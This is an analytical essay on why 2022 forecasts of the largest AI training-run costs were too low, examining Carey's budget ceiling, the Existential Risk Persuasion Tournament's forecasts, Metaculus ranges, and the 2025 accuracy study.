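The race among cloud companies was the hardest to foresee. One tournament team mentioned strong competition between rich companies, and Microsoft had already paid for a partner's compute. But even Branwen, who believed in scaling more than almost anyone, thought an arms race unlikely. ChatGPT's popularity made one more likely, and nobody could have known about that in advance. Forecasters could still have given a race a chance of, say, 10 percent, which would have raised the top of their ranges without moving their medians much.

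The mistake about borrowing was partly avoidable. The richest companies' accounts showed that they could borrow heavily, so a calculation of the most they could spend should have included debt. It was much less clear whether they would need to borrow, and financial analysts missed that need as late as December 2025. It was reasonable to leave debt out of a forecast for 2024, when new borrowing equaled only 9 percent of the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

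### Correcting one assumption at a time

A simple model shows how much each assumption lowers the cost of the largest run a company could afford in 2024:

cost of the largest run = 8% × price of the hardware the company can use for it

New machines lose about 8 percent of their value during a three-month run. At the start, all five assumptions hold. The company has Carey's research budget of $20 billion and must buy all of the run's hardware with it, so the run costs $1.6 billion, leaving out electricity. Each later row corrects one assumption and keeps the other four:

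| Assumption corrected | New input | Hardware available | Cost of the run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion research budget | $20 billion | $1.6 billion | – |
| Research budgets | $139 billion, Alphabet's 2017 reserves and operating cash flow | $139 billion | $11 billion | 7 times |
| Own hardware | The run pays only for the 8% it uses up | $250 billion | $20 billion | 12.5 times |
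| Product revenue | $8.7 billion more, OpenAI's expected 2024 costs | $28.7 billion | $2.3 billion | 1.4 times |
| Race | A budget 30% larger | $26 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.3 times |
| Borrowing | $100 billion of debt, the low end of Cotra's range | $120 billion | $9.6 billion | 6 times |

The revenue row uses OpenAI's costs because the company covered them with sales and with money from investors who expected more sales. The race row assumes that rivalry alone explains why capital expenditure grew 56 percent in 2024 instead of the 20 percent analysts expected. Both inputs are generous. Budgets also grew after 2017, but the model leaves that out so that each row changes only one thing.

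The corrections for hardware, research budgets and borrowing are the largest, and they are the ones a forecaster could have made from public information. Revenue and rivalry add little to what a company could afford in 2024. They mainly gave companies a reason to spend money they already had, which this model doesn't measure. Revenue also grew, and if the company could add OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales from late 2026, about $108 billion a year, it could use more than six times as much hardware as at the start.

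The $250 billion of machines in the hardware row is more than any company could have put into one run. The five hyperscalers together spent $241 billion on long-lived assets of every kind in 2024. A company that tried would have been limited by the supply of chips before it ran out of money.

Even with all five assumptions, the model allows a run that costs six to ten times as much as the largest run of 2024 probably did. Developers didn't reach the lowest of these limits, so the assumptions can't explain why the tournament's forecast for the largest run was too low. They matter much more to an estimate of how much companies could spend on AI in total.

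### The forecasters' defense

The forecasters can fairly reply that critics hold them to claims they never made. Carey called his figures upper bounds, and his date for the government's limit depended on "a broadly similar economic situation to the present one". He doubted that the growth rate would last, and it did not. A better ceiling would barely have changed his dates, since even one 12.5 times higher adds only 15 to 18 months.

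But Carey also used the ceiling to estimate how large the last affordable run would be, and the error matters a great deal for that estimate. If chip prices fell slowly, the trend would end at his $20 billion ceiling with a run of about 13 million petaflop/s-days. He compared this with the smaller amount of compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood, about 7 million petaflop/s-days by a middling estimate.

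Carey's next milestone was simulating a brain for nearly 300 years, the time a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played to surpass people. That would take about 100 million petaflop/s-days, far more than the last run would use. If the ceiling is instead Alphabet's $139 billion, the last run reaches about 125 million petaflop/s-days and passes both milestones. Carey guessed that AI with general human abilities might arrive before or after the Go milestone, so a low ceiling could have changed a reader's view of what the trend would produce before it ended.

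A better defense of the forecasters is that we judge them in hindsight. After a boom, people easily find the evidence that it was coming and forget the evidence against it. Someone who weighed both in October 2022 could well have expected a weak 2023, and would have been right. If the public had ignored ChatGPT, companies might have built far fewer data centers, and cautious forecasts of total spending might now look sensible.

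That wouldn't have made the superforecasters' median of $35 million for the largest run correct, because OpenAI had probably already spent more than that on GPT-4. Forecasters could have found some errors without hindsight. Hadshar reports that some participants relied on outdated hardware prices, and so predicted that the cheapest computation in the future would cost more than it already did.

### Ranges in place of one number

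A forecaster in 2022 couldn't have known which growth rate would hold, but could have calculated what each published rate implied. The table starts from a cost of $10 million in mid-2022 and applies two and a half years of growth. The lower figure in each range assumes the price of computation falls quickly, as Carey thought possible, and the higher figure assumes it falls slowly.

| Growth in the compute of the largest run | Cost at the end of 2024 |
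|---|---|
| Costs stay flat, as they had since about 2018 | $10 million |
| Doubles every 10 months, Sevilla and colleagues' rate for the largest systems | $18 million to $51 million |
| Doubles every 6 months, the rate Epoch AI used in 2022 | $75 million to $200 million |
| Doubles every 3.5 months, Carey's figure for the old trend | $900 million to $2.4 billion |

A forecaster who treated every row as plausible would have given a range of $10 million to $2.4 billion. That range is very wide, but it includes the probable outcome of $160 million to $260 million, and its width would have shown readers how little anyone knew.

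The superforecasters' median of $35 million was a defensible central guess because it fits the 10-month doubling time well. Their range, typically $10 million to $70 million, was harder to defend because it stopped just below the costs implied by a six-month doubling time. In effect, they gave less than a 1 in 20 chance to a growth rate that specialists were using that same year.

Other forecasters were less certain. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the middle half of the crowd's forecast for the first year ran from $60 million to $214 million, and Metaculus resolved the question at $178 million. In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the middle half of one forecast ran from 7,700 to 37,300 petaflop/s-days, and the result was 13,500.

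These ranges cover the middle half of the probability, while the tournament's cover 90 percent. If the crowd's forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their 90 percent range spans a factor of about 22 for cost and nearly 50 for compute. The superforecasters' range for cost spans a factor of seven. Widening it to a factor of 22 around the same median would have put its top at about $165 million, just below the probable outcome.

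The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters. A crowd's combined forecast includes disagreement among its members, which widens its range, whereas the tournament's range is that of a typical forecaster. The Metaculus cost forecasts may also date from after ChatGPT's release, although better information should have narrowed them.

A forecast range can still be too low if it is based on a period of slow growth. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI extrapolated past trends in May 2023 and gave an 80 percent range of 34 to 91 percent for yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs. Costs since GPT-4 have grown by about 80 to 120 percent a year, near or above the top of that range. Epoch's range was still far closer to actual growth than the 6.4 to 11 percent implied by the superforecasters' figures.

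Cotra made a similar mistake about algorithmic progress. Her spending forecast was fairly close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 200 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That error is the main reason her date for transformative AI now looks too late. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had warned that her model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as this one. Using a range for each input would have shown how much her date depended on algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least.

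### The 2025 accuracy study

The tournament's organizers later checked its short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the assumption of no change, but no such evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

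The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI was different. For four AI results, the institute reported the probability that participants had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
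| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts. Their low forecast of training costs therefore fits a wider pattern of expecting too little from AI.

The forecasters didn't doubt new technology in general, and they were too optimistic about carbon capture and hydrogen. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

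The institute doesn't mention the spending question in its summary of the results. Question 46 asked about the end of 2024, so it could have been among the 38. But developers don't publish what their largest runs cost, and under the tournament's rules a panel of experts decides such a question if there is no authoritative source. The study's overall scores are therefore weak evidence for or against the spending forecasts.

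### Why the flat record would have misled

Although simple rules did so well, extending the recent trend in training costs would have made the superforecasters' forecast worse. The largest known run had barely grown from 2018 to 2021, and its cost was still around $10 million, so both rules would have given about $10 million for the end of 2024. That is too low by a factor of 16 to 26, compared with five to seven for the superforecasters' median.

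Starting the trend in 2012 would have given $900 million to $2.4 billion, which is too high by a factor of about 3.5 to 15. The result of extending a trend therefore depends on the starting year, which a forecaster has to choose by judgment.

A forecaster who asked why the compute record was flat could have seen that it might soon rise, because language models were only then catching up with DeepMind's unusually large game programs.

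Nvidia's data-center sales were a better guide than the flat record, but a projection using their growth rate of about 54 percent a year would still have put the cost of the largest run at only about $30 million by the end of 2024. No single series reliably predicted the cost of one run.

Extrapolation worked much better for total spending. If the hyperscalers' capital expenditure had kept growing at its 2020 to 2022 pace, it would have reached about $260 billion in 2024, only 8 percent above the actual figure. The close match was partly luck, because spending fell in 2023 and then jumped. But total capital expenditure combines thousands of purchases by several companies, so one unusual project distorts the total far less than it distorts a record for the largest training run.
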